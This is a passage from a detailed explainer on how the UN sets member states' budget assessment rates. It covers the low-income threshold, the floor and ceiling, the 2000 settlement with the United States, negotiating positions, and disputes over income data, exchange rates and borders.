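The threshold can also magnify a fall in a state's share of world income. Argentina fell below it in the six-year run, and its rate dropped by 31.8 per cent while its income share fell by 16.2 per cent. In 2017 the UN Committee on Contributions looked at 22 states that had crossed the threshold over four scale periods. According to the United Nations, 15 had only moved up, two had only moved down, and five had done both. The largest increase in a rate was 300 per cent and the largest decrease was 66 per cent. The states' own incomes also changed,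 so the threshold explains only part of these extremes.

### Doubling at the floor

Rates have three decimal places, so a state that rises from the floor of 0.001 per cent at least doubles its rate. Djibouti's rate doubled at the last update, when its share of world income rose by 9.2 per cent. Guyana is an extreme case. It grew rapidly from a low starting rate and crossed the income threshold in the three-year run. Its rate rose by 175 per cent, from 0.004 to 0.011 per cent, while its share of world income rose by 60 per cent.

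The UN Committee on Contributions considered adding a fourth decimal place, which would let rates near the floor rise in smaller steps. It saw little need, because states leaving the floor would still pay more and it thought every member could afford the sums involved. Djibouti's extra thousandth of a per cent costs about $34,500 a year. Large percentage changes for the smallest contributors are therefore mostly a product of rounding. China's 31 per cent increase, by contrast, moved almost five percentage points of the budget.

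### Limiting change directly

For the scales from 1986 to 1998, the UN's scheme of limits restricted how far a member's rate could rise or fall from one scale to the next. A government could then plan its payments with some confidence, whatever happened to its income or currency.

When a rule holds one state's rate below the formula's result, other states have to pay the difference, including states whose own incomes have not grown. Under limits on decreases, a state in economic decline keeps paying a rate based on income it no longer has. The UN Committee on Contributions says that the scheme was complex to operate and created distortions of its own, which is why the Assembly phased it out.

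China's record gives an idea of how large such distortions could have become. Its rate rose by an average of 38 per cent at each of the eight updates since 2001–2003. Suppose the UN had limited every increase to 25 per cent, a figure chosen here only for illustration:

1.539 × 1.25⁸ = 9.2

Under a rule meant to spread changes over time, China would now pay 9.2 per cent of the budget instead of 20.0, and other members would have to cover the remaining 10.8 points. The rule would have postponed about half of the increase in China's share for a quarter of a century.

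Removing the limits was awkward too, since states that had benefited from them faced a backlog of increases. The Assembly halved the scheme's effect for 1995–1997 and ended it over the 1998–2000 scale, with a 15 per cent limit on the extra points that went to developing countries that had benefited from the scheme. It then added the transitional measures of 2001. Members had rejected permanent limits but still wanted temporary ones when a large increase was coming. The United Nations reports that its Committee on Contributions agreed in 2024 that the method should not include a scheme of limits, and repeated this in June 2025.

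### Sharing the cost of relief more smoothly

A narrower remedy would leave large changes alone and remove only the jump at the income threshold. The UN could divide the cost of low-income relief among all members, as it did until 1979. Or it could treat low income the way it treats debt, by reducing the income that counts for poorer states and recalculating everyone's share. In the notation of the formula, with L as the total relief in points, this second method would give

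s₃ = s₂ × [1 − 0.8 × (T − y)/T] / (1 − L/100), if y is below T

s₃ = s₂ / (1 − L/100), if y is above T

The two lines give the same result when y equals T, so the jump disappears. The current six-year run has 8.537 points of relief, so every state's share, after any reduction of its own, would rise by 9.3 per cent.

Poorer states would pay for much of this smoothness. A state with income per person between about $10,250 and the $11,473 threshold would lose more from the general increase than it gained from its own small discount, the same problem that ended the earlier arrangement. States below the threshold would together bear about 2.7 points of the cost of their own relief. The charge on rich states would fall from 22.7 to 9.3 per cent, but they would later lose part of that saving, because the American share would also grow and other members would have to cover the excess above the ceiling.

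In 2017 the UN Committee on Contributions also discussed a neutral zone around the threshold, in which states would neither receive relief nor pay for it. According to the UN's record, some members objected that any new measure could create new discontinuities. A simple example supports this objection. If the zone began 10 per cent below the world average, it would split one jump into two, because a state would lose an 8 per cent discount at once on entering the zone from below and face the full charge on leaving at the top.

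Members who favour a smoother method point to states whose dues swing dramatically as they cross the threshold in one scale and cross back in another. Those with reservations reply that many large changes reflect real growth and that the six-year base period already softens them, according to the UN Committee on Contributions. The base period does soften some changes, and it spared China part of its increase in 2025, but China may receive the rest in 2028. Real growth doesn't explain why a 10.6 per cent rise in a state's income share should produce a 31.1 per cent rise in its rate. The better argument for the present rule is that it keeps states with below-average income from paying for their own relief, which neither of the smooth alternatives does.

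### Capping the gap between rate and income

In 2022 some members of the UN Committee on Contributions proposed a safeguard that would cap how far a state's rate could exceed its share of world income. The old scheme of limits compared a state's new rate with its previous one, so it slowed every change, justified or not. The safeguard would compare the rate with the state's current income share, so a state's rate could still double if its income did. The Statistics Division therefore told the Committee that the two measures were not analogous, and likened the safeguard to the ceiling for least developed countries.

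Japan has made a similar case in the Fifth Committee. It said it had accepted paying more than 20 per cent of the budget in earlier years because the rate matched economic realities at the time. But it argued that the gap between a state's rate and its income share should stay within a reasonable range, as IISD reported.

At the Committee's request, the Statistics Division calculated the effect of capping each state's rate at 20 per cent above its income share. Most rich states now pay 26 per cent more than their income share. The cap would cut Japan's rate from 6.930 to 6.600 per cent and Germany's from 5.692 to 5.425. Across all the rich states, the cuts would total about 2.2 percentage points. The United States is at its ceiling and the poorest states pay fixed rates, so China and the middle-income countries would have to make up the difference. If they shared it in proportion to their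 present rates, China would take on about 1.4 points and pay 21.4 per cent.

Opponents said in 2024 that the cap would offset the relief for low-income states and depart seriously from capacity to pay. The arithmetic supports the first objection, because low-income relief is the main reason rich states pay more than their income shares. Capping the excess would therefore largely cap their contribution to that relief. Supporters answer that income share is the basis of capacity to pay and that the cap would reinforce this principle. Which side is right about capacity to pay depends on how much weight income per person should carry, which a formula can't settle.

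The size of the limits matters as much as the decision to have them. The Division also tested a version with limits of 30 per cent above and 60 per cent below a state's income share. The upper limit would have slightly reduced the rates of Germany and Australia in 2022–2024, but it would not reduce them now. If the lower limit acted as a minimum, India's rate would rise from 1.106 to about 1.261 per cent.

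Some members of the UN Committee on Contributions noted that developing countries' rates had risen a great deal and proposed instead that any cap protect the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. Former communist economies in transition would not have to absorb the percentage points taken off the protected countries' shares. The Committee asked the Statistics Division for figures on this version too, and in June 2025 it decided to keep studying safeguard measures.

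## Who chose the ceiling, the floor and the relief, and what is still fought over?

Governments chose the numbers in the formula that don't come from statistics, and they kept changing them for half a century. An annex to the 2024 report of the UN Committee on Contributions lists the ceiling, the floor and the terms of relief for every scale since 1946. The table shows the scales with the main changes. Its last two columns cover relief for states with low income per person.

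| Scale | Ceiling (per cent) | Floor (per cent) | Threshold | Gradient (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–1947 | 39.89 | 0.04 | Case by case | Case by case |
| 1948 | 39.89 | 0.04 | $1,000 | 40 |
| 1954 | 33.33 | 0.04 | $1,000 | 50 |
| 1971–1973 | 31.52 | 0.04 | $1,000 | 50 |
| 1974–1976 | 25 | 0.02 | $1,500 | 60 |
| 1978–1979 | 25 | 0.01 | $1,800 | 70 |
| 1983–1985 | 25 | 0.01 | $2,100 | 85 |
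| 1995–1997 | 25 | 0.01 | World average | 85 |
| 1998–2000 | 25 | 0.001 | World average | 80 |
| 2001–2003 to 2025–2027 | 22 | 0.001 | World average | 80 |

Between 1946 and 2001, the General Assembly changed the ceiling 12 times, the gradient six times and the floor three times, counting the scales left out of the table. It has not changed any of them since.

### The American rate, from 39.89 to 25 per cent

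For most of the UN's history, the United States has been assessed at the ceiling rate. The Assembly had lowered the ceiling to a third of the budget by 1954, and it cut less than two more percentage points over the next two decades. For the 1974–1976 scale, it then lowered the ceiling from 31.52 to 25 per cent, more than twice the reduction that the United States obtained in 2000.

The same scale was also more favourable to poor states. The Assembly halved the floor, raised the threshold from $1,000 to $1,500 and raised the gradient from 50 to 60 per cent. The lower ceiling and the larger discounts left more of the budget to the states in between, although new members, including the two German states that had joined in September 1973, could pay part of it.

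Under another limit, in force from 1956 to 1976, no state paid more per inhabitant than the largest contributor did. This protected small, rich members. The Assembly decided to abolish the rule in November 1974, on the advice of the UN Committee on Contributions. The Assembly can therefore remove part of the formula even when some members clearly benefit from it.

### Relief for poor and indebted states

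The scale has included relief for low income from the start. In February 1946 the Assembly instructed the UN Committee on Contributions to take income per head into account, because comparing national incomes alone could give anomalous results. The Committee made individual allowances for the first scale, and a formula replaced them in 1948.

The gradient in that formula was only 40 per cent, so even a state with almost no income kept 60 per cent of its share. From 1983 the gradient was 85 per cent, and such a state would have kept 15 per cent. The reduction to 80 per cent in 1998 affected the poorest states most. Before any floor or ceiling, it raised what a state with almost no income keeps from 15 to 20 per cent of its share, an increase of a third. For a state at half the threshold, the figure rose from 57.5 to 60 per cent, an increase of about 4 per cent.

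A country paying the original floor of 0.04 per cent would owe $1.38 million a year on the 2026 budget, compared with about $34,500 at the present floor of 0.001 per cent. In 1992 the Assembly set the special ceiling for least developed countries at 0.010 per cent, which was also the floor, so all of these countries paid the same rate until 1998. The tenfold cut in the floor that year let the smaller ones pay less. It also ended a guarantee, in force since 1983, that their rates would not rise, though the special ceiling still limited any increase.

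The debt-burden adjustment came last, in 1986. The present method, which diplomats call the debt-stock approach, deducts a fixed fraction of a state's total foreign debt. The alternative, the debt-flow approach, deducts what the state repaid. The Assembly switched to debt flow for 1998, then returned to debt stock for 1999 and has used it since, though several governments still want the debt-flow approach.

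### The settlement of 2000

In the late 1990s the United States owed the UN so much that it was in danger of losing its vote in the General Assembly. Congress then passed the Helms–Biden agreement, named after Senators Jesse Helms and Joe Biden, which made payment of the arrears conditional on UN reforms. One result was a lower American share of the regular budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026). Congress has often made payment conditional on policies it wanted, including caps on American assessment rates.

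The Assembly met the demand by lowering the ceiling from 25 to 22 per cent. The Group of 77 (2025) and China described this as a political compromise to get the arrears paid and so improve the UN's finances. That is hard to dispute, because no income statistic produces the figure of 22, and the American share before the ceiling was applied was still above 30 per cent in the calculation for 2007–2009.

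The Assembly settled the rest of the method in resolution 55/5 B. It kept the gradient at 80 per cent and the threshold at the world average, based the debt adjustment on stocks, and combined three-year and six-year base periods. Developing countries thus kept the main forms of relief in the same settlement that gave the United States its lower rate.

Other members had to take up the three points. Their combined share rose from 75 to 78 per cent, so each state's rate went up by about 4 per cent, apart from the few very small or very poor states with fixed rates. Put differently, about 3/78 of what a state paid in 2001–2003 was due to the lower ceiling:

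Japan: 19.605 × 3/78 = 0.75 points

Germany: 9.813 × 3/78 = 0.38 points

China: 1.539 × 3/78 = 0.06 points

Japan alone initially covered a quarter of the American reduction, and China about 2 per cent. Of the 3.283 points that the ceiling shifts in the current scale, China takes 0.630, or 19 per cent, and Japan about 0.32, or 10 per cent. The concession cost the developing countries little when they accepted it, but China, the largest of them, now pays more for it than any other state.

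The cut came just as the scheme of limits ended, so some members faced increases that the scheme had postponed as well as their share of the three percentage points. The transitional measures of 2001 softened the largest increases.

A lower ceiling would also reduce what the United States pays for peacekeeping. The UN divides peacekeeping costs by starting from the scale and adding a surcharge for the five permanent members of the Security Council. When the United Nations (2026) billed members for its observer force in the Golan Heights, the surcharge raised China's rate from 20.004 to 23.766 per cent and France's from 3.858 to 4.584 per cent, an increase of 18.8 per cent in both cases. The American peacekeeping rate of 26.15 per cent is the 22 per cent ceiling plus nearly the same surcharge. At that surcharge, each percentage point off the ceiling takes about 1.2 points off the American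 share of peacekeeping costs.

The United States was to pay off its arrears once, but the lower ceiling it received in exchange has applied to nine scales so far. In October 2025 the Group of 77 urged the Assembly to review the arrangement, citing paragraph 2 of resolution 55/5 C. It also said it would ask for the full history of American payments, to determine whether the lower ceiling had achieved its purpose. The group has an obvious reason to ask, since American arrears to the regular budget were $2.037 billion in April 2026.

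### Europe's objection in 2009

The round at the end of 2009 was more typical, with no special payment on offer. InsuranceNewsNet's *Fifth Committee, Concluding Session, Recommends 2010-2011 Budget of $5.2 Billion* (2009) reproduces the UN's account of the final meeting. The old scale was due to expire on 31 December, and delegates reached agreement in the last hours of talks that ended very early on 24 December.

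Sweden, speaking for the European Union (EU), objected that EU members paid 40 per cent of the budget but had 30 per cent of the world's income. They therefore paid about a third more than their income share, and most rich states paid close to the same premium under the formula at the time. The UN Committee on Contributions put low-income relief for the 2010–2012 scale at 9.564 points. European and other states above the threshold, apart from the United States, bore the cost.

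However, the ceiling also contributed to Europe's ten extra points. In that scale it moved 5.625 points from the United States to other members, whose combined share rose from 72.375 to 78 per cent, or by 7.8 per cent. Without that last step, the EU would have paid about

40 / 1.078 = 37.1 per cent

So roughly three of the ten points came from the American ceiling and the rest mainly from relief for poorer states.

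The Fifth Committee kept the formula anyway and approved the text without a vote. Members who wanted changes got a promise that the whole method would be reviewed, with a decision in time for the 2013–2015 scale. Japan called this a successful compromise and stressed that the review was to take place "with a sense of urgency". Japan also cited the compromise as a reason for voting against a Russian amendment on exchange rates, which lost 85 to 22, with 27 abstentions.

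The review did not change the formula, and for 2013–2015 the Assembly applied the same elements to new data, again without a vote. Europe had obtained a deadline, but members had not agreed on what would happen if they missed it.

### What each group wanted in 2024

Fifteen years later the positions were much the same, although China paid far more. In October 2024 Uganda, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, rejected any change to the base period, the income measure, the exchange rates, the low-income adjustment and its gradient, the floor, the ceiling for least developed countries or the debt adjustment. Uruguay said they "are not negotiable", according to the United Nations' *Chair Calls for Fresh Ideas, Pragmatism to Tackle Many Challenges*.

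Only the 22 per cent ceiling was missing from that list. Uruguay called the ceiling contrary to capacity to pay and a fundamental source of distortion, and noted that it had benefited only one state. Egypt, speaking for the African Group, agreed and argued that the political circumstances behind the 2000 agreement no longer existed.

According to the United Nations summary of its speech, the United States replied that the 22 per cent ceiling had been part of the method since 1945. But the ceiling has been 22 per cent only since 2001.

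The European Union criticized the relief. In its *EU Statement* (2024), its delegate asked for a debt adjustment based on flows of public debt. She accepted that the low-income adjustment should remain a key component, but said it did not target relief to the low-income countries that genuinely need it. The statement does not mention the ceiling, although raising it would also save EU members money. Germany, for example, pays about 0.26 percentage points more because of the current ceiling, or $9 million a year on the 2026 budget.

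Australia, speaking also for Canada and New Zealand, took a middle position. It said the formula was imperfect and could be refined, but that all 193 members had agreed to it.

#### Debt: a long argument over a small sum

Members of the UN Committee on Contributions have argued about debt relief at a level of detail out of proportion to the money involved. Those who want reform point out that states in fact took about 9.5 years on average to repay their foreign debt in 2017–2022, rather than eight. Using the actual figure would lower the yearly deduction from 12.5 to about 10.5 per cent of debt, and total relief would fall by about a sixth:

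0.766 × 8/9.5 = 0.645 points

The difference is 0.12 points, worth roughly $4 million a year to all the indebted states together.

Members also disagree about what the debt adjustment is for. Some say it should apply to every state if it measures capacity to pay, and to states with serious debt problems if it is meant as relief. They add that private companies often borrow to grow, so private debt can raise a country's capacity to pay. Others reply that GNI includes private income, so the formula should also count private debt. They prefer debt stocks because a state that can't afford to repay has large debts but small repayments, so it would lose relief under the flow method.

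This last argument is a strong one against flows, at least for states in default, but it does not justify an eight-year repayment period that the data no longer support. Some members have suggested the obvious compromise of keeping stocks and changing the period to 9.5 years, but the Assembly has not taken it up.

#### Low income: a larger argument

Much more money depends on the income threshold. The threshold is the world average income, which rose from $4,851 in the 2001–2003 scale to $11,685 in the current one, but the number of states receiving relief stayed between 130 and 134. When poor countries grow, they also raise the average, so they take longer to pass it.

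Critics in the UN Committee on Contributions conclude that the adjustment has become general rather than targeted. Of the 133 states that receive relief in the six-year run, 106 are middle-income countries by the World Bank's classification, and the 51 upper-middle-income countries get 32.4 per cent of the relief. Defenders answer that the world average reflects economic reality, that several countries have grown past it and now pay for others, and that total relief has fallen from a peak of 10.132 points in 2016–2018 to 7.897 points.

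The UN Statistics Division tested several other thresholds on the six-year data:

| Threshold | Income per person | Relief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| World average (present rule) | $11,473 | 8.537 |
| World Bank limit for lower-middle-income countries | $4,125 | 2.965 |
| World Bank limit for low-income countries | $1,053 | 0.131 |

A threshold of $4,125 would concentrate relief on low-income and lower-middle-income countries, as the critics want. It would also reduce the relief that most of those countries get, because the discount depends on how far a state is below the threshold. Take a state with an income of $2,000 per person. At present it keeps

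0.2 + 0.8 × 2,000/11,473 = 34 per cent

of its share. With the lower threshold it would keep

0.2 + 0.8 × 2,000/4,125 = 59 per cent

and its share would rise by 73 per cent before any floor or ceiling. Targeting of this kind takes relief away from middle-income states without giving any of it to poorer ones. The poor states could be compensated with a higher gradient, but even a gradient of 100 per cent would leave this one keeping 48 per cent. The Group of 77 can therefore hold together on the issue, since the change would hurt its poorer members as well as its richer ones.

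A milder option would be to fix the threshold at some year's average and raise it only with inflation. The Committee has accepted this as a possible alternative. States would lose little relief at first, but fewer would qualify as real incomes rose. A state would also no longer lose or gain relief because of how other countries performed.

### The developing countries' share

Delegates in October 2024 also cited figures, some of which do not match the adopted scales. The Group of 77 and China put the developing countries' collective share at 30.98 per cent for 2025–2027. China pays 20.004 per cent, almost two-thirds of that share, so the other developing countries together pay about 11 per cent.

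The group said that its share had more than tripled in ten years, which is almost certainly an overstatement. For that to be true, the group could have paid at most 10.33 per cent under the 2013–2015 scale. China, Brazil and India alone paid 8.75 per cent then, which would leave less than 1.6 per cent for well over a hundred other countries. Those others now pay about 8.5 per cent, so their share would have had to grow more than fivefold while India's rate rose by two-thirds and Brazil's fell by half. China said that the group's share had quadrupled in 15 years, which implies an even lower starting point of about 7.7 per cent.

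A threefold rise better fits the period since 2001, when China, Brazil and India together paid only 4.1 per cent. In its 2025 statement, the Group of 77 said the increase had been significant, particularly since 2000, but gave no multiple.

The group is right that the burden is shifting to developing countries and that developed countries pay a shrinking share, as the rates of Japan and Germany show. But China's rate alone rose by 14.9 points between 2013–2015 and 2025–2027, so most of that shift comes from the growth of one economy. China's representative called the trend unfair and contrary to capacity to pay. This objection is weak against an increase that follows income, but stronger against the jump in China's rate at the low-income threshold.

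### Why the formula has lasted

Almost every group dislikes some part of the formula, but the Assembly has renewed it eight times. This is partly because each proposed change would leave some countries worse off, and they can calculate their losses before the talks begin.

| Proposed change | Points at stake | Who would pay more |
|---|---|---|
| End the American reduction at the ceiling | 3.283 | The United States |
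| Lower the income threshold to $4,125 | 5.572, in the six-year run | Most states that now receive low-income relief |
| Assume that states repay debt in 9.5 years | About 0.12 | Most indebted states |
| Cap rates at 20 per cent above income share | About 2.2 | China and middle-income states |

The old formula is also the easiest to fall back on. A scale expires after three years, so members have to adopt a new one, and the UN Committee on Contributions normally has a table applying the old formula to new data ready by the end of June. A group that wants a different formula has to gather support for a different table in the few months before Christmas.

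The record since 2009 supports this. When the Assembly adopted the 2022–2024 scale, it recognized that the method could be improved and asked the UN Committee on Contributions for recommendations. The Committee reviewed the whole method in 2024 but put off the questions of debt relief, low-income relief, the floor, the ceilings, large changes in rates and annual recalculation. It was waiting for guidance from the Assembly on each of them, so each body could refer the question to the other.

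In December 2024 the Fifth Committee approved the existing formula again, by 151 votes to 5 with one abstention, after Russia demanded a vote in a dispute over statistics. The Group of 77 has more than 130 members, so at least 90 of them must have voted in favour. According to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves $3.72 Billion Budget for 2025*, Egypt, speaking for the African Group at the same meeting, called the ceiling an "aberration" that the Assembly should correct.

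Losers and a convenient fallback do not explain everything. The Assembly made 21 changes to the ceiling, the gradient and the floor before 2001, and those changes had losers too. One possible difference is that the UN was growing then. It had 51 founding members and 189 by the end of 2000, and the Assembly could use each newcomer's contribution to lower someone else's rate. Only four states have joined since. Growth would help to explain the large cut of 1974, but not the one in 2000, when newcomers could cover almost none of the three-point reduction. That time, the United States could offer to pay the money it already owed.

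The ceiling is the hardest rule to explain by counting winners and losers. Raising it would cost one member money and save money for most of the others, both in Europe and in the Group of 77. Under Article 18 of the Charter, budgetary questions need a two-thirds majority of the members voting. The Group of 77 has roughly that many votes by itself, so if the number of winners and losers decided the matter, the ceiling would have been raised long ago.

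More likely, the United States can protect the ceiling because it can withhold its contribution. A rate of 25 per cent would bring the UN no extra money if Congress refused to pay more than 22, and Congress showed in the late 1990s that it was willing to let arrears build up. Several delegations' preference for settling budget questions by consensus also helps, since a majority that imposed a higher rate on one member would invite others to do the same. The ceiling still reflects the balance of power in 2000, although the shares beneath it have changed enormously.

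A stable formula has not made the talks short either. The 2009 and 2024 rounds each ended a week before the old scale expired. Delegates had fewer results to choose from than if they had reopened every share, but every three years they repeated their arguments about the formula's elements and used all the time available.

### What is due in 2027

The current scale ends on 31 December 2027. If the usual timetable holds, the UN Committee on Contributions will run the formula in June 2027 on income data for 2020–2025, and the Fifth Committee will negotiate the 2028–2030 scale that autumn.

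No group has moved much so far. In June 2025 the UN Committee on Contributions kept all the elements of the scale under review and decided to consider further "the scope of any reform", according to the United Nations. It scheduled its next session for 1 to 19 June 2026. The United Nations reported that when the Fifth Committee took up the scale in October 2025, it sent the Assembly a resolution on states seeking to keep their votes despite arrears.

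The Group of 77 added one demand that October. It wants organizations with enhanced observer status, such as the right to speak in the Assembly's general debate, to pay as observer states do. The group named no organization, but the description fits the European Union. The UN's two observer states, the Holy See and Palestine, pay half of a notional rate calculated from their income. The equivalent for the EU is unclear because its 27 members already pay on the same income. The demand may be more useful as a reply to European criticism of relief than as a source of money.

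In 2026 the argument over UN finances has been largely about unpaid dues. In April the Trump administration reportedly offered to pay a significant part of what it owed if the UN changed its pension system and cut senior posts, among other reforms. In May the Group of 77 said that one member's arrears were the root cause of the organization's cash crisis. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could revisit approaches like the Helms–Biden agreement. The conditions reported in April concern spending rather than assessment rates, but the United States has obtained a lower ceiling in exchange for paying arrears before. The Fifth Committee's current session runs until 14 December 2026, according to the United Nations' *Programme of work and Documentation of the 81st Session*, and is not due to produce a new scale.

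China's growth may change the next negotiation more than any of these statements. If China's rate reaches the ceiling, the Group of 77 could no longer say that the ceiling benefits only one state, and China, the group's largest member, would have less reason to want it raised. Further increases in China's share of world income would no longer raise its rate, and other UN members, including developing countries, would pay the difference.

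## Can the data be kept out of politics?

Diplomats bargain over the ceiling and the relief but leave the income figures to the UN Statistics Division. This is one of the main attractions of a formula, because a government that dislikes its new rate has to challenge a statistic rather than another government. But statisticians also have to choose how to fill in missing figures, when to treat an exchange rate as misleading, and what rule to use for assigning disputed territory to countries. In 2024 the treatment of disputed territory became part of a quarrel that ended in a recorded vote on the whole scale.

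### Where the income figures come from

Every year the Statistics Division sends a national accounts questionnaire to each country's statistical office. If a government doesn't reply, or replies only in part, the Division turns to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank, the UN's regional commissions or the government's own publications. If those are not enough, it makes an estimate. The UN Committee on Contributions reported how many of the 193 member states fell into each group in June 2024.

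| Income year | Questionnaire from the government | IMF or World Bank | Other official bodies | Estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 147 | 40 | 2 | 4 |
| 2019 | 144 | 43 | 2 | 4 |
| 2020 | 133 | 48 | 2 | 10 |
| 2021 | 124 | 50 | 2 | 17 |
| 2022 | 104 | 51 | 2 | 36 |

The gaps are largest in the most recent years, which count the most. Eighty-nine governments had not supplied their own questionnaire for 2022.

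The estimates are less arbitrary than they might seem, because for most of the 36 states the Division had an official figure for gross domestic product, the value of what a country produces. To get from there to GNI, it only had to estimate the income residents earn abroad, which is added, and the income foreigners earn in the country, which is subtracted. Differences in accounting standards are also a minor problem, since the five states that still report under rules from 1968 together have 0.152 per cent of world income.

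Gaps in the data have had a larger effect on the choice of income measure. In 1995 a working group of the General Assembly agreed that gross national disposable income was in theory the best measure of capacity to pay. It includes transfers such as the money migrants send home, which GNI leaves out. A country with a GNI of $100 billion and $20 billion in net transfers has a fifth more to spend than its GNI indicates. But the working group thought disposable income impracticable at the time because the data were scarcer and less reliable. Data for recent years are still scarce. By June 2024 only 65 states had supplied the figure for 2022, and they pay just 39 per cent of the budget under the 2022–2024 scale. The formula therefore uses GNI, which benefits countries that receive large transfers.

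Debt and population figures also have weaknesses. Eleven states that qualified for debt relief were missing from the World Bank's debt database, and only three of them supplied figures when the UN asked. The UN Population Division produces the population figures by combining censuses, surveys and registers, and it may revise a country's past figures when a new census arrives.

### Revisions that arrive too late

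Statistical offices usually publish provisional, then revised, then final estimates of national income. The UN Committee on Contributions found that later revisions would in some cases have produced significantly different rates from those the Assembly had already adopted. The adopted rates stay in force anyway. A revision can affect only the next scale, provided the year it covers is still in the base period.

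Suppose a rich state pays 1 per cent of the budget, and its income for 2022 turns out to be 10 per cent higher than the figure used. Since 2022 has a weight of about a quarter, the state's rate is roughly 2.5 per cent too low. It saves about $860,000 a year, or $2.6 million over the three years of the scale. If the next scale uses data for 2020–2025, the corrected figure will count for only a twelfth of the result, and the formula has no step for recovering the underpayment. Revisions to 2017, 2018 or 2019 that arrived after June 2024 will never affect anyone's rate, because those years will have left the base period.

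This gives a government some reason to be slow in reporting good news, and it means that honest errors are never corrected retroactively. States tolerate this more easily when the sums are small. Libya's rate rose from 0.018 to 0.040 per cent in the current scale, which costs it about $760,000 more a year, after it submitted revised data that changed both the level and the growth of its income. Libya asked the Committee to review the exchange rate used for its currency, and the Committee refused.

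### When a market exchange rate is not good enough

Exchange rates leave more room for judgement than income figures do. The formula's "market" rates are those that each country's monetary authority reports to the IMF, and they include official rates that governments set. If a government holds its currency at 10 to the dollar while domestic prices and incomes triple, the country's income in dollars also triples, even though real incomes have not changed.

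The UN Committee on Contributions uses two tests to find such cases. The first compares the growth of a state's income per person, in dollars, with growth in the world as a whole. The state's growth factor should be between 0.67 and 1.5 times the world's. If world income per person rose by 20 per cent, a factor of 1.2, a state would pass with anything from a fall of about 20 per cent to a rise of 80 per cent:

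0.67 × 1.2 = 0.80

1.5 × 1.2 = 1.80

The second test uses a valuation index, which reflects how far a state's prices have moved relative to US prices. The index should be between 0.8 and 1.2 times the average for all members.

In 2024 the tests flagged seven states. The Committee then compared different rates for converting their incomes: the operational rate, which the UN uses for its own payments in a country, and price-adjusted rates, which correct the exchange rate for inflation.

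| State | Effect of the alternatives on measured income | Rate the Committee used |
|---|---|---|
| Angola, Yemen | No material difference | Market |
| South Sudan | Lower with price-adjusted rates | Market |
| Sudan | Lower with the UN operational rate than with the market rate; price-adjusted rates gave more than the operational rate | Market |
| Iran | Same pattern as Sudan | Price-adjusted, 2018–2022 |
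| Lebanon | Much lower with every alternative | Price-adjusted, 2018–2022 |
| Venezuela | No market rate after 2017; price-adjusted rates gave more than the operational rate | Price-adjusted, 2017–2022 |

Lebanon is the clearest case for an exception. Every alternative exchange rate gave a much lower income than the market exchange rate, and its diplomats could point to limits on cash withdrawals and a central bank that had lost almost two-thirds of its hard currency. Lebanon's assessment rate fell by 39 per cent.

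Iran also bargained over which exchange rate would be used to measure its income. Its deputy foreign minister appeared before the Committee to ask for the UN operational rate, which would have given a lower income than either the market rate or a price-adjusted one. One Committee member agreed with him. The Committee accepted that the market rate distorted Iran's income but replaced it with a price-adjusted rate. Iran therefore got an exception, though not the one that would have saved it the most money, and its assessment rate rose by 4 per cent.

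The Committee converted Venezuela's figures for 2017–2019 at the UN operational rate when it prepared the previous scale, but at a price-adjusted rate when it prepared the current one. It had reasons for both choices, but a state could hardly have predicted them from the formula.

Iran, Lebanon and Venezuela together pay only 0.477 per cent of the budget, about $16.5 million a year. Still, the Committee has looked for a more mechanical procedure and has not found one it trusts. It tried different ranges for the two tests and averaged exchange rates over three and six years, but neither made the results more reliable. It had concluded at earlier sessions that no single criterion would solve every case automatically, so it uses the tests only to decide which states to examine. A formula for compute quotas would need a similar procedure for bad data, and people to run it.

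States have also tried to change the exchange-rate rule by vote. Russia's unsuccessful 2009 amendment would have used price-adjusted exchange rates to set assessment rates, InsuranceNewsNet reports. Russia's next challenge to the data was about territory and population.

### A dispute about borders

A statistician has to know a country's borders to measure its income. Governments disagree about borders in several parts of the world, so anyone compiling a table of all member states has to decide how to treat each disputed territory.

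At the June 2024 session of the UN Committee on Contributions, one member, whom its report does not name, asked the Committee to include a long passage on the subject. He argued that the UN's income and population data for several states potentially violated resolutions of the Security Council and the General Assembly. His text would have had the Committee make these changes:

| Data on | Treatment he proposed |
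|---|---|
| Mayotte | Move from France to the Comoros |
| Northern Cyprus | Add to Cyprus |
| East Jerusalem | Move from Israel to the State of Palestine |
| Golan Heights | Move from Israel to Syria |
| Chagos Archipelago | Add to Mauritius |
| Kosovo | Add to Serbia |
| Russia's population | Take the recent Russian census into account |
| Ukraine | Bring into line with IMF figures |

No other member supported the text. One objected that the Russian census includes the population of Crimea, which the Assembly regards as part of Ukraine. Using it would contradict the Assembly's resolution on Ukraine's territorial integrity. The member who had proposed the text asked for a vote. Many colleagues objected because the Committee works without voting, and too few members were present to hold a vote. The proposer then dissociated himself from the table of results.

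The UN department responsible for the statistics replied that it follows the Assembly's resolutions and the advice of the UN's legal office, and that its way of presenting data implies no opinion about the legal status of any territory. That is a reasonable position for a statistical office, but the data still depend on a decision about where borders lie. The statisticians leave that decision to political and legal bodies and follow their instructions.

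Some of the states concerned can't have cared mainly about the amount they pay. The Comoros already pays the minimum rate of 0.001 per cent, so adding Mayotte's income to its own could not lower its bill and could raise it. But the Comoros would gain a UN table that treats Mayotte as Comorian.

Russia's census is different, because population affects the relief for states with low income per person. The proposed text mentioned this relief. A larger population lowers income per person, and Russia's is close to the threshold for relief. Germany was above the threshold in both runs of the formula, and its share rose by 18.4 per cent at the low-income step, while Russia's rose by only 6.3 per cent, from 1.873 to 1.991. Russia must therefore have been below the threshold in one run and above it in the other. The size of the increase suggests that it was slightly below in the six-year run and above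 in the three-year run.

If a higher population figure had put Russia just below the threshold in the three-year run as well, it would have escaped that run's surcharge of about 13.7 per cent. Since the final rate is the average of the two runs, and the later steps enlarge the difference slightly, the saving would have been roughly

1.873 × 0.137 × 1.06 / 2 = 0.14 points

or $4.7 million a year on the 2026 budget. This is a rough figure, because it assumes that Russia's share before the step was the same in both runs, and the census might not have raised the population enough. But it shows that a dispute over who lives where can also be a dispute over money.

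### The votes of December 2024

When the Fifth Committee began its work that October, Russia's delegate said that the economic and population figures had to be reliable, verifiable and comparable. According to the United Nations, he had many questions and wanted "unambiguous answers" from the Statistics Division and the Committee on Contributions.

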